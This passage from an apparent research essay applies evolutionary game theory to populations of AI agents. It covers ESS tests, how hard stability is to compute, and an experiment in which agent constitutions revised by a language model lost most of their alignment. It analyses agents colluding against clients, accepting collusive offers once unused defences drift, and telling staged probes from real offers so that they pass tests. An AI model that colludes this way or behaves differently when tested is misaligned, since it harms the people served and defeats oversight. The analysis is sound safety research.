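The only equilibrium is to choose each option with probability one half in both rounds, and this mixture passes the ESS test in each round taken separately. But a variant that always chooses R and then r can invade. Both the variant and the incumbent earn 0.5 against the incumbent, so the tie-break compares their payoffs against the variant, where the variant earns 4 and the incumbent earns 2.75. A developer could therefore check an agent's behaviour at each stage of a task, find it stable every time, and still miss a variant that changes two stages together. However, Cressman also reports that this equilibrium is globally stable under the replicator dynamics when each individual plays a single complete plan. As in Taylor and Jonker's three-strategy game, failing the ESS test doesn't mean that the population will leave the equilibrium.

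### What unused defences allow

In the collusion game, the tie between reporters and accepters matters because of a third policy, the offerer. A rare offerer earns 5 when it meets an accepter and nothing when it meets a reporter. If accepters make up a share a of the population, it earns 5a on average, compared with 3 for everyone else. Offerers therefore earn more than the others once accepters exceed 60 percent. Below that threshold, the share of accepters can drift upward without selection opposing it, so this is another route for an indirect invasion.

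The damage can be temporary. Suppose accepters have drifted to 80 percent, reporters make up the other 20 percent, and a handful of offerers appear. Under the replicator dynamics, offerers grow to about 15 percent. But reporters get 3.5 when they receive an offer, while accepters get 2, so accepters become scarcer. Eventually offering is no longer an advantage and the offerers die out, leaving about 49 percent accepters. Then the drift can start again. If no reporters are left when the offerers arrive, offerers rise to half the population and stay there.

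The accepters do not harm the client as long as nobody makes an offer. Testing agents only in normal operation would therefore not distinguish a population of reporters from one that is one step away from widespread collusion.

### The limit ESS

Selten solved this by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. In a perturbed game, every player must choose certain actions with at least some small probability, so play occasionally reaches situations it would otherwise avoid. A limit ESS is a strategy that ESSs of perturbed games approach as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero. A sequence of games with no mistakes also counts, so every direct ESS is a limit ESS. In a sequel of the same name, Selten (1988) corrected an error in the 1983 conditions for showing that a strategy is stable, and proved that his model of animal contests with ritual fights and escalation satisfies the corrected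 conditions.

Reporting passes this test. If agents make an offer by mistake in a fraction η of matches, an accepter gets about 1.5η less per match than a reporter. However small η is, reporting is then strictly better than accepting, and working is still better than offering. The incumbent is an ESS of each perturbed game and therefore a limit ESS of the original game.

The limit ESS applies to many more games than the ESS, but it doesn't always exist either. According to *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, every finite game with perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium (one where nobody gains by deviating) that survives small mistakes. But rock-paper-scissors has no limit ESS, because its only equilibrium already uses every action, and allowing small mistakes doesn't make that equilibrium an ESS.

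A bigger problem is that the test depends only on the sign of the advantage, not its size. If mistaken offers occur in one match in a thousand, accepters lose 0.0015 per match, or 0.05 percent of their fitness of 3. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance only when the population is larger than one divided by the relative fitness difference, here about 2,000. The Moran process from the previous section gives these results if fitness equals payoff.

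| Population | Chance that one accepter takes over, relative to a neutral variant |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 58% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% |

So in a population of 200, the defence is almost as vulnerable as it would be without mistakes. Imperfect retraining can also make the defence fail in a population of any size. If 3 in 10,000 reporters turn into accepters in each round of copying and none turn back, selection removes accepters so slowly that they build up to about 60 percent of the population. At that level, offering becomes advantageous.

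### Probing rare situations

Developers could strengthen selection by staging offers. If one match in 20 contains a staged offer, accepters lose 0.075 per match, or 2.5 percent of their fitness. Selection then outweighs chance in populations above about 40. With the same retraining error rate of 3 in 10,000, accepters would settle at just over 1 percent of the population. Regular attacks by an invader in the previous section preserved a defence in the same way, but staged offers don't require real colluders.

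Two conditions must hold for this to work. First, the results must affect which agents get copied. If a developer records that an agent accepted a staged offer but deploys the agent as widely as before, the test creates no selection against it.

Second, agents must not be able to tell staged offers from real ones, which means that both must belong to the same information set in the game tree. If an agent can distinguish them, perhaps by reasoning about its own training, they form two information sets and a policy can respond differently at each. A variant that reports staged offers and accepts real ones earns the same as the incumbent as long as no real offers arrive. Staging more offers wouldn't help, because the variant reports them all. The response to real offers could then drift, because selection would act only on the response to staged ones.

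The mistakes in Selten's theory don't have this problem, because an offer made by mistake is still a real offer. The theory also assumes that mistakes lead play into every part of the game tree that needs protecting. But a developer has to choose which situations to stage, and those left out remain as unprotected as before.

### A limit ESS that almost any disturbance can dislodge

Neutral stability is a natural fallback, since few strategies pass the strict test. It allows ties in the second comparison of the ESS test, so u(A,B) need only be at least as high as u(B,B). Immanuel Bomze and Jörgen Weibull showed that a population starting close enough to a neutrally stable strategy stays close under the replicator dynamics. But the population may not return to the strategy after a disturbance, so repeated small disturbances can move it away. Reporting in the collusion game is neutrally stable,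 and so is the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors.

A limit ESS is the limit of strategies that pass a stricter test than neutral stability, but it need not be neutrally stable itself. Heller (2014), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, showed this with a game in which two players choose simultaneously among three actions. Van Damme's 1987 textbook contained a mistaken proof that every limit ESS is neutrally stable, and later papers cited the result as well known.

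| | Against c1 | Against c2 | Against c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 earns | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| c2 earns | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| c3 earns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without mistakes, c1 is clearly unsafe. It isn't neutrally stable, because c2 earns 2 against c1, the same as c1 earns against itself, and c2 earns 3 against itself while c1 earns only 1 against c2. Under the replicator dynamics, any population that starts with some c2, however little, ends up entirely c2, because c3 always does worst and dies out, after which c2 earns more than c1.

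Now let every player choose each action with probability at least η. The incumbent plays c1 as often as it can and plays each of the other two actions by mistake with probability η. Against this population, c1 and c2 earn the same from meetings with c1. From meetings with the mistaken actions, c1 earns η + 4η = 5η and c2 earns 3η + η = 4η. So c1 earns η more than c2, and the incumbent is an ESS of the perturbed game. This holds for every small η, so c1 is a limit ESS.

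However, the invasion barrier is small. If a share ε of the population switches to playing c2 as often as possible, c1's advantage falls to about η − 2ε, so the barrier is only about η/2, half the mistake rate. If each mistake happens once in a thousand choices, a variant at 0.1 percent of the population is already past the barrier. The barrier shrinks to zero as mistakes become rarer.

According to Heller, the definition of a limit ESS implicitly assumes that invaders are arbitrarily rare compared with incumbents making mistakes. The definition requires a positive barrier for each mistake rate, but the barrier can vary with the rate. The assumption fits AI systems poorly, because a company that tests a new model on 1 percent of its traffic introduces an invader far more common than many of its existing model's errors.

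Heller fixes this with the uniform limit ESS, which requires a single barrier that works for the whole sequence of perturbed games. Invaders must still be rare compared with the population, but they no longer have to be rare compared with the mistakes. The action c1 fails this test. Heller proves that every uniform limit ESS is neutrally stable. If the incumbent earns strictly more than an invader whose population share is below a fixed barrier at every mistake rate, it must earn at least as much as that invader when the mistakes disappear. The stricter definition seems to exclude few strategies that researchers want to keep, since every limit ESS in the applications Heller checked satisfies it.

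Heller shows that a seemingly simpler requirement, that a strategy be both a limit ESS and neutrally stable, is too weak. He adds an opening stage to the game, in which each player chooses whether to take a fixed payoff. If both do, they earn 2.5 each and the game ends. Otherwise they play the three-action game. A population that takes the fixed payoff, and would play c1 if the second stage arose, meets both conditions. But when mistakes occasionally lead to the second stage, a small group that would play c2 there can outperform the incumbents.

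The next step is probably similar to the one in the collusion game. Once more than half the population would play c2 in the second stage, a player who refuses the fixed payoff and plays c2 earns more than 2.5 on average, so the second stage is no longer rare. Here the change raises each player's payoff from 2.5 to 3, but it may not benefit the people they serve.

The uniform test has another gap, because a uniform limit ESS, like a limit ESS, needs only one favourable sequence of mistakes. In Heller's three-action game, c1 has the advantage only if mistakes involving c3 are more than two thirds as common as mistakes involving c2, so someone who wants to certify c1 can assume equal rates. Heller had earlier proposed a strict limit ESS, which must survive every sequence in which all mistakes are possible. He notes that neither the strict nor the uniform version implies the other. Developers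 would need to measure the relative rates of a trained model's different errors before relying on any certificate that assumes particular rates.

### When recurring mutation selects the right response

There is a more encouraging result for games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The standard way to solve these games is backward induction, which means finding each mover's best choice at the last decision points, then working back to the beginning while treating the later choices as settled. If the collusion game worked like this, one agent would choose whether to make an offer, and the other would see that choice before responding. The responder would report, because 3.5 is more than 2. The first agent would therefore work, because 3 is more than 0.

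In *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, Sergiu Hart (1999) asked whether evolution finds the backward-induction solution without any reasoning by the players. His model has a separate population at each decision point. In each period, one randomly chosen individual from each population may change its action. Selection moves it, with a fixed probability, to an action that earns strictly more, if there is one, and mutation gives it a random action with a small probability μ.

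Drift in unused responses can help as well as harm, as one of Hart's examples shows. The first player can stop and get 1, or continue. If it continues, the second player chooses between a bad outcome that gives both players nothing and a good one that gives the first player 2 and the second 1. A population can stay in a state where first players stop because second players would choose the bad outcome. But second players never have to act while first players stop, so the frequency of that choice drifts. Once more than half of the second players would choose the good outcome, first players get more on average by continuing, and selection takes the population to the backward-induction solution.

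In small populations, drift can also lead away from backward induction, and other equilibria can remain stochastically stable. Hart's main theorem rules this out in large populations. If μ goes to zero while every population grows, and population size times μ stays above some fixed positive number, then nearly all individuals choose their backward-induction action nearly all the time, even at decision points that play rarely reaches. *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* (Gorodeisky, 2006) showed that the condition on population size times μ is unnecessary.

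The sequential collusion game illustrates the mechanism. If a mutation produces an offerer in a population of m first movers, the offerer remains for about m periods, until the process picks that individual again. Meanwhile, responders face offers and selection favours reporting. Mutations among responders occur at a rate proportional to μ, while selection for reporting operates in a share of periods proportional to μm, so in a large population selection outweighs mutation. Play may need several mutations to reach a response several steps off the normal path, but these can happen one after another, so the result doesn't depend on the nearly impossible simultaneous mistakes that drive some other long-run predictions.

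The apparent conflict with the earlier finding that selection for reporting is very weak arises because selection in Hart's basic model depends on whether an action is better, not on how much better it is. Hart remarks that if the size of the difference matters, large populations may weaken selection, because one individual then has little effect on average payoffs. In the collusion game, one offerer among m first movers gives reporters an advantage of 1.5/m, or about 0.5/m of their fitness. Multiplying by a responder population of the same size gives 0.5, whatever m is. Selection outweighs chance only when this product is well above 1, so a single stray offerer protects reporting no better among a million agents than among a hundred. The protection depends roughly on the number of offerers present at a time.

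### One policy for many situations

Hart's use of a separate population for each decision makes sense if a different gene controls each one. An AI policy is more like a whole organism, since the same network makes every decision and operators copy or discard it as a unit. Hart discusses this limitation and suspects that his result would still hold with some dependence between a player's decisions.

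Later work found games in which evolution does not always select the backward-induction outcome. *Evolutionary Stability in General Extensive-Form Games of Perfect Information* (Xu, 2013) shows that when a player may move more than once along the same path, a game can have stochastically stable states outside the backward-induction outcome, even with unlimited populations. A revised version, *Stochastic stability in finite extensive-form games of perfect information* (Xu, 2013), gives a "centipede-trust game" in which both the backward-induction outcome and another that is better for the players are stochastically stable. A follow-up, *The instability of backward induction in evolutionary dynamics* (Xu), finds that the backward-induction outcome itself may not be stable in large populations.

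Copying whole policies can also destabilize an equilibrium when a policy's decisions are unrelated. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Extensive Form Games*, Sandholm's 2004 review of a book by Cressman, describes a version of rock-paper-scissors whose only equilibrium is globally stable under the replicator dynamics. Cressman adds a fair coin toss that both players see before they choose. The coin doesn't affect the payoffs, but players can now behave differently after heads and after tails, and the equilibrium becomes unstable.

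The reason is that the two responses are correlated, so selection on one also changes the other. If knowing how an agent plays after heads didn't help predict how it plays after tails, selection would work on each response separately and the population would return to equilibrium. Trained networks probably have many correlated responses, because the same parameters affect behaviour in many situations. For example, a variant could spread because it writes better code, and its worse response to collusion offers would spread too. Proving that reporting is stable in the collusion game alone doesn't rule this out.

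### What hidden information changes

Backward induction works because the last mover knows where it is in the tree. With hidden information, the best choice at an information set depends on how likely the player is to be at each decision point in the set, which in turn depends on what the rest of the population does. *Stochastic evolutionary stability in extensive form games of perfect information* (Kuzmics, 2004) extends Hart's conclusion to a model where players also hold beliefs about how others would act, under a somewhat stronger condition on the number of mutations. Kuzmics suggests that similar results might hold for games with hidden information but doesn't prove any.

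A small change to the collusion game shows why the extension is difficult. Suppose offers are ambiguous, so a message like "let's coordinate on the invoice" could be either an attempt to collude or an honest request. Reporting a collusive message still earns 1.5 more than agreeing to it, but reporting an honest one earns 0.5 less because it delays the job. If a fraction q of these messages is collusive, reporting has the higher expected payoff only when 1.5q > 0.5(1 − q), or q > 1/4.

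In a well-behaved population, almost all such messages are honest. Selection then favours agents that agree to everything, so always reporting isn't a Nash equilibrium. As these agents spread, collusion becomes advantageous, the share of collusive messages rises, and reporting eventually does better again. The population might cycle or settle at a mixture with some collusion. Rare staged offers wouldn't prevent this. Staged and real offers together would have to make up more than a quarter of all ambiguous messages, or the penalty for accepting one would have to be much larger.

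Even in the original game, where offers are unmistakable, the available tests are either too strict or too weak. The strict test rejects reporting because it rejects any policy with a defence that normal play never uses. The weaker tests all accept reporting. Even the uniform limit ESS does, because a barrier of 50 percent, for example, works at every sufficiently small mistake rate. But chance and small retraining errors can still erode reporting, so a developer who treated any of the weaker tests as a guarantee could deploy a certified policy that later loses this defence.

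## Computation: testing a strategy against every invader

The collusion game has few enough strategies to check by hand, but larger games need a computer. Checking that the incumbent is a Nash equilibrium is quick. Testing the pure strategies is enough, because a mixture never earns more against the incumbent than the best pure strategy in it. The tie-break is harder to check, because a mixture can invade even when none of the pure strategies in it can invade alone.

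### Why the check is hard

Nisan (2006), in *A Note on the Computational Hardness of Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, illustrates the problem with a game in which an incumbent faces many alternative behaviours, some pairs of which are "linked". When two different alternatives meet, they earn 1 each if they are linked and 0 if they aren't. An alternative earns 1/2 against itself. In one version of the game, every meeting that involves the incumbent pays both sides 5/6, so every invader earns as much against the incumbent as the incumbent earns against itself. Whether the incumbent is stable then depends on how much each invader earns against itself.

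| Invader | Earns against itself | Incumbent earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Even mixture of two linked behaviours | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Even mixture of three, all linked to each other | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Even mixture of four, all linked to each other | 7/8 | 5/6 |

The incumbent is an ESS unless three of the behaviours are all linked to each other. With a higher payoff in place of 5/6, the linked group that matters could have ten members, and 100 behaviours contain 17 trillion groups of ten. Clever searches can skip most of these groups, but nobody has found a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game for every game.

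Nisan's game shows that checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is coNP-complete. Etessami and Lochbihler, in *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, point out that the same result follows from their earlier construction. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof. Here the proof is an invader, which anyone can confirm by computing a few payoffs. Most computer scientists believe that "yes" answers to coNP-complete problems don't always have short proofs. If so, a developer who found an invader could easily show that a policy is unstable, but a developer with a stable policy might have no short proof to give a regulator, who would have to repeat the search.

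Deciding whether a game has any ESS is probably harder, because it adds a search over incumbents to the search over invaders. Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, proved that this problem is Σ2P-complete. The class Σ2P contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, whatever the reply, some condition holds?" Even a perfect solver for NP problems, which involve only whether a suitable choice exists, could probably not solve these directly. A developer who already has a policy faces only the coNP problem of checking it against every invader, while someone designing incentives under which some stable policy exists faces the harder problem.

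Simulating the replicator dynamics doesn't avoid the difficulty. Avramopoulos (2015) shows in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that checking whether a strategy is an ESS remains coNP-complete in games where both players always receive the same payoff. In those games, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, so deciding whether it is asymptotically stable is equally hard.

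These are worst-case results, and Conitzer notes that games in practice may have structure that makes them easier. Etessami and Lochbihler identify an important easy case, the regular ESS, where the incumbent already uses every pure strategy that is a best response to it. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a strategy is a regular ESS. Etessami and Lochbihler also cite John Harsanyi's result that almost all games have only regular equilibria, where "almost all" assumes that the payoffs for each combination of strategies can be chosen independently. In a game tree, they can't always be. In the collusion game, for example, small changes to the payoffs at the end points wouldn't break the tie between reporters and accepters.

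### Ganzfried's algorithm

Ganzfried built an algorithm for two-player symmetric games with hidden information and perfect recall. A payoff table for such a game needs a row for every complete plan, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree. The algorithm instead uses the sequence form, which lists only the sequences of actions a player can take through the tree. Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (*Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games*, 2013) note that the sequence form's size is linear in the size of the tree.

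A realization plan gives each sequence a weight, which is the probability that the player makes all the choices in it if the other moves allow them. In the collusion game, the plans are as follows.

| Sequence | Reporter | Accepter | Offerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action yet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Work | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Work, then report | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Work, then accept | 0 | 1 | 0 |

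The weights of "offer" and "work" must add up to 1, and the weights of the two responses, "report" and "accept", must add up to the weight of "work". "Offer, and report" and "offer, and accept" have the same realization plan, so Ganzfried treats them as one strategy, which removes the duplicates that troubled Selten. Reporters and accepters still have different plans, so they remain tied.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

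1. Find a symmetric Nash equilibrium x, meaning a plan that is a best response to itself.
2. Search for an invader. Among all plans y that earn as much against x as x does, find the one that minimises u(x,y) − u(y,y). If the minimum is zero or less, y can invade or at least persist, and x is not an ESS. If the minimum is positive, or no other plan ties with x, the algorithm accepts x.
3. Look for another equilibrium, as far as possible from those already found, and stop when none is far enough away to count as new.

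For the reporter, step 2 would find the accepter. The two tie in every meeting, so the minimum is no higher than zero and the algorithm rejects reporting. A developer who wants to test one policy only needs to confirm that it is an equilibrium and run step 2.

All three steps are quadratic problems that can have many local optima, where a simple search would get stuck. Ganzfried uses commercial software that guarantees a global optimum, within small numerical tolerances.

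### Results on small games

Ganzfried first tested the algorithm on a model of cancer cells. Chance sets the therapy to low or high. Two cell lines can't observe which, but each gets a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and then multiplies, becomes drug-resistant or goes dormant. The algorithm found seven symmetric equilibria in 0.287 seconds. In all of them, cells multiply after a signal that suggests low therapy. Three are ESSs, and in each of them cells always make the same choice after a signal that suggests high therapy. In the other four, cells randomise after that signal. These are not ESSs, because in each case some mutant does as well against the equilibrium strategy as that strategy does against itself, and does better against other mutants of its kind than the equilibrium strategy does.

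Ganzfried then generated 25 random games of the same form for each of 16 sizes. These are the smallest and largest.

| | 2 signals, 3 actions | 5 signals, 6 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of equilibria found | 2.40 | 11.56 |
| Average number of ESSs found | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Share of games with at least one ESS | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Median time | 0.1 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Mean time | 0.24 seconds | 165 seconds |

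In the largest games, each player has 7,776 complete plans but only 31 sequences. An older approach would have to try every set of plans that a mixture might use, and the number of those sets has more than 2,300 digits. The mean time is far above the median because a few games took much longer than the rest, as one might expect of a problem that is hard only in some cases.

The share of games with an ESS falls as the number of signals increases, from 0.80 with two signals to 0.51 with five, averaged over the four numbers of actions. It hardly changes as the number of actions increases.

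Even 0.44 is probably too high for games like the collusion game. In all of Ganzfried's test games, chance sends a signal and each player then moves once, so play reaches every information set whatever the players do. Many strategies in game trees fail to be ESSs because they include responses that normal play never uses, and these test games have no such responses.

### What the numerical test leaves out

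Step 2 ignores invaders whose plans are within a distance of δ = 0.01 of the incumbent's. This matters less than it seems. Suppose y ties with x, and let A be the payoff matrix. Etessami and Lochbihler use the identity

u(y,y) − u(x,y) = (y − x)ᵀA(y − x)

Doubling every difference between the invader y and the incumbent x quadruples the invader's advantage without changing its sign. So if a nearby variant can invade, an exaggerated version of it can too, and the algorithm will find that version if it is at least 0.01 away from x. Such a version always exists if every sequence the incumbent uses has a weight of at least 0.01, which is true of any policy that never randomises. The algorithm can therefore miss invaders only when the incumbent does some things very rarely.

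A second tolerance makes the test stricter, because the algorithm accepts a strategy only if the minimum in step 2 exceeds 0.00001. The incumbent's advantage over nearby variants shrinks with the square of their distance from it, so the test can reject a true ESS whose advantage over similar variants is slight. The algorithm also treats equilibria within about 0.03 of each other as the same, so it can miss some.

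A more serious omission is that the algorithm doesn't report an invasion barrier, which can be tiny even for a strategy that passes.

The algorithm also handles only two players, while many AI systems interact in larger groups. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) gives an algorithm for three or more. It starts from a payoff table, so it lacks the advantages of the sequence form, and combining the two is left to future work. With three players, a second tie-break applies if an invader also ties in groups that contain one other invader. In 100 random three-player games with eight strategies each, the algorithm found 1,482 equilibria. Quick tests against pure strategies settled all but 206 of them, and the full search took an average of 15 seconds per game.

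In theory, extra players make the problem harder. Blanc and Hansen (2022), in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, prove that checking whether a strategy is an ESS in a five-player game is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. They also cite a four-player game with an ESS that has no single barrier against all invaders. So with more than two players, a policy can pass the test even though, however small a share of the population invaders start with, some invader can succeed.

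### A cheaper test that also gives a barrier

If the incumbent is the only best response to itself, no invader ties with it and step 2 is unnecessary. Ganzfried notes that this can be checked in the sequence form with linear programming, which can solve very large problems quickly. For an incumbent that doesn't randomise, one linear program can find the highest payoff against it. A second can find the plan that earns this payoff and overlaps least with the incumbent's. If that plan is the incumbent's own, the best response is unique. Ganzfried suggests this shortcut but has not yet built it into the algorithm for games with hidden information.

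Many ESSs fail this test. In the three-player experiment with eight strategies, only 109 of the 258 ESSs had a unique best response. Reporting in the collusion game also fails, because it ties with accepting.

The quick test can also give a lower bound on the barrier without measuring how invaders do against each other. Suppose every other pure strategy earns at least G less than the incumbent against incumbents, and no two payoffs in the game differ by more than c. Then the barrier is at least G/(G + c). In the running example, G is 1 and payoffs range from 1 to 5, so c is 4 and the bound is 0.2, which equals the exact barrier. A developer who can limit the range of payoffs in an environment can therefore guarantee some protection even against variants that cooperate perfectly with each other.

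### Estimating the game for a neural policy

None of these methods can be applied directly to a large neural network. The sequence form is no larger than the game tree, but the tree is enormous. An agent that writes ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences.

The exact test is also too strict for most language models, which choose outputs at random and give almost every possible output at least a small probability. If one of those outputs lowers the payoff, a variant that produces it slightly less often earns more, so the original isn't even a Nash equilibrium. A developer would have to treat such outputs as mistakes, as Selten did, or test a version that always picks its most likely output.

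In empirical game-theoretic analysis, by contrast, researchers choose a finite list of policies, simulate matches between them, put the average payoffs in a table, and analyse the table like any other game (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024). The policies can be neural networks, since the method needs only the results of their matches. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), for example, used data from DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo.

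Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction of three goods, sold one after another to three bidders. Each bidder always offers a fixed fraction of what the next good would add to its total value. They ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of the fractions 30, 50 and 70 percent. When all three bid 30 percent, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches to 50 percent earns 44.2, and one who switches to 70 percent earns 28.9. Bidding 30 percent is therefore the unique best response to itself, by a margin of 7.3, and an ESS of the estimated game.

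### How many matches are enough

Averages from simulations contain errors, so researchers have worked out how many matches keep all the errors small at once. Suppose the payoff in a single match varies over a range of c, and the table has N payoffs. To have every average within e of its true value, except with probability q, it is enough to run

m = c² · ln(2N/q) / (2e²)

matches for each combination of policies. This formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. With 20 policies that meet in pairs, a payoff range of 10, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, it requires about 48,400 matches per pairing, or 10 million in total. Halving the error would quadruple these numbers.

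The formula uses the largest variance that the range of payoffs allows. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) notes that the formula is therefore loose when the actual variance is much lower, and uses bounds that take variance into account. In the example, if every payoff had a variance of 1 instead of the maximum of 25, such a bound would require only about 2,600 matches per pairing.

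Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* that, when payoffs are estimated accurately, with high probability every equilibrium of the simulated game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game, and every approximate equilibrium of the estimated game is also an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

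Approximate equilibrium is weaker than evolutionary stability, which can depend on exact ties. No number of matches can show that two payoffs are exactly equal, so this method can confirm an ESS only if the incumbent is clearly the best response to itself. Suppose simulations of the running example gave exactly the right averages, but the developer knew only that each was within 0.1 of the true value. A's edge of 1 in meetings with incumbents could then be as low as 0.8, and its deficit of 4 in meetings with invaders could be as high as 4.2. The barrier against B would still be at least 16 percent. If each average could be off by 0.5, the edge could be zero, so the data would not guarantee any barrier.

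The formal bounds are often very cautious. In a smaller auction with 20 simulations per combination, Wellman and colleagues calculated that each payoff could be off by up to 5.63, but nobody could gain more than 0.01 by deviating from the equilibrium they estimated. They also used the bootstrap, which randomly resamples the existing data to see how much the results vary, and estimated with 95 percent confidence that the possible gain was at most 0.72. The bootstrap has often been accurate in such tests, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

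### Policies that are not on the list

More matches make the table more accurate, but they don't test policies outside it. Wellman and colleagues note that adding strategies to a game can raise but never lower the most a player could gain by deviating from a given strategy. In their auction, adding a 40 percent bid reduces the margin from 7.3 to about 1, because a bidder who switches to it when the others bid 30 percent earns 50.48. The original table doesn't show this, and the expanded one doesn't show whether bidding 35 or 20 percent would earn even more.

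Lengthening the list from 20 policies to 200 raises the number of pairings from 210 to 20,100, and the example above would then need 1.4 billion matches. Larger groups need even more matches, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players.

Researchers therefore often estimate some payoffs without simulating them. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Shao and colleagues that fills in missing payoffs cautiously, favouring equilibria that the available data support relatively well. This caution is sensible because simple estimates can mislead. In the auction, averaging the results for 30 and 50 percent would predict a payoff of 47.85 for the bidder who switches to 40 percent. The resulting margin of 3.65 would be more than three times the simulated margin.

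A better way to choose additions is to search for policies that beat the incumbent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a framework from DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning to train new policies against the current equilibrium and adds them to the list. Finding a successful invader proves that the incumbent is unstable, but if training finds none, a different method or training budget, or a later round of retraining, might still produce one.

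## Controlled experiment: language-model agents with evolving constitutions

The methods in the previous section all need a list of variants to test. A language model can produce variants by rewriting agents' instructions. Chassang proved that one population of aligned agents is evolutionarily stable, then simulated similar agents while a language model kept revising their written principles. These agents lost most of their alignment within 100 rounds.

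### The farming economy

Each agent manages a farm that grows either barley or hops. A round goes as follows:

1. **Planting.** The agent chooses between two seed colours. Yields differ from farm to farm, so it has to learn which colours grow well.
2. **Trade.** Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. Making beer takes both crops, and the two trade only if both agree. Each agent can see what its partner's constitution says about sharing and trading.
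3. **Division.** The agent sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. **Replacement.** Some farms close and new ones open. A farm's chance of winning each new farm is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits its constitution.

A constitution is a short list of principles in plain English, and it is the only thing an agent remembers from one round to the next. Farms that send beer to humans have less to invest, so selection favours selfishness unless other farms refuse to trade with selfish ones.

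For the proofs, Chassang simplifies this economy. Every trade yields the same amount, and a policy is a row of switches. The first switch makes a farm send a fixed share s of its beer to humans. The second makes it refuse partners that don't share, the third makes it refuse partners that lack the second switch, and so on up to a fixed depth. The last switch is recursive and makes a farm refuse any partner whose switches, including this one, are weaker than its own. A policy's fitness is the amount it invests.

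Chassang counts alignment as evolutionarily stable if the population recovers from every sufficiently small invasion and humans receive a positive amount, however small. A population that sent humans one bottle in a thousand could therefore qualify.

### Which populations can resist invasion

Altruists trade with anyone and give humans a share s of what they earn. A selfish variant trades just as often but keeps everything, so it invests 1 per trade while an altruist invests 1 − s. If s is one half, the variant invests twice as much, and if 40 percent of farms turn over each round, it grows from 1 percent of the population to a majority in about 15 rounds.

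First-order enforcers share, and they refuse to trade with farms that don't. A lone selfish farm has no one to trade with among them, so it can't invade directly. But an altruist does exactly as well as the enforcers, because everyone it meets shares. This makes it a neutral invader, like the accepter in the collusion game. If the fraction of altruists drifts above 1 − s, a rare selfish farm can exploit them and out-invest everyone else.

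Adding more layers of checking doesn't solve the problem. No farm refuses partners for lacking the highest-level check in use, since that would be a check one level higher. A variant that drops this check is therefore accepted by the same partners as the original policy and refuses no more of them. It never invests less than the original policy, so selection never reduces its share relative to that policy, and the population doesn't recover.

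The recursive switch closes this gap because dropping any switch, including the recursive one, is grounds for refusal. Suppose every farm has all its switches on, which makes it what Chassang calls an altruistic norm enforcer, and a variant appears with share ε. The enforcers trade with each other and invest (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average. The variant can trade only with its own kind, so it invests at most ε. The enforcers invest more whenever

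ε < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

When farms share half their beer (s = 1/2), the invasion barrier is one third. This barrier holds against every other combination of switches. More generous populations are easier to invade. The barrier falls from 47 percent when farms share a tenth of their beer to 17 percent when they share four fifths.

The game has a second stable population, made up of purely selfish farms, and unlike the first it is not good for people. A rare variant that makes any check refuses the selfish farms around it, so it has almost nobody to trade with. A variant that shares without checking does trade, but it invests only 1 − s each time. When s is one half, norm enforcers would need to make up more than two thirds of the population to take over.

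### Design and results

Chassang ran ten simulations per constitution, each with a different random seed, using OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna. Each simulation had 100 farms, all starting with the same constitution, and lasted 100 rounds. Forty farms were replaced in every round. Each farm also had a 25 percent chance per round that the model would erase one of its principles and write a new one, using only that farm's latest round as context. The model then revised every farm's whole constitution, which could hold at most ten principles of 50 words each. Chassang chose these high rates to speed up evolution and keep costs down.

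The altruist constitution requires farms to return at least 50 percent of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing. The altruistic enforcer constitution adds a rule to reject partners who don't commit to returning at least 40 percent. The norm enforcer constitution also requires farms to reject partners who don't screen their own partners in the same way.

Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with public weights. This table gives the share of beer that went to humans, averaged over the whole run.

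| Starting constitution | gpt-6-luna | Qwen3-8B (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 16.9% (0.9) |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 25.2% (1.8) |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 27.1% (1.1) |

The order matches what the theory suggests, but enforcement only delayed the decline. By rounds 80 to 100, the gpt-6-luna farms were sending about 6 percent of their beer to humans, whichever of the three constitutions they started with.

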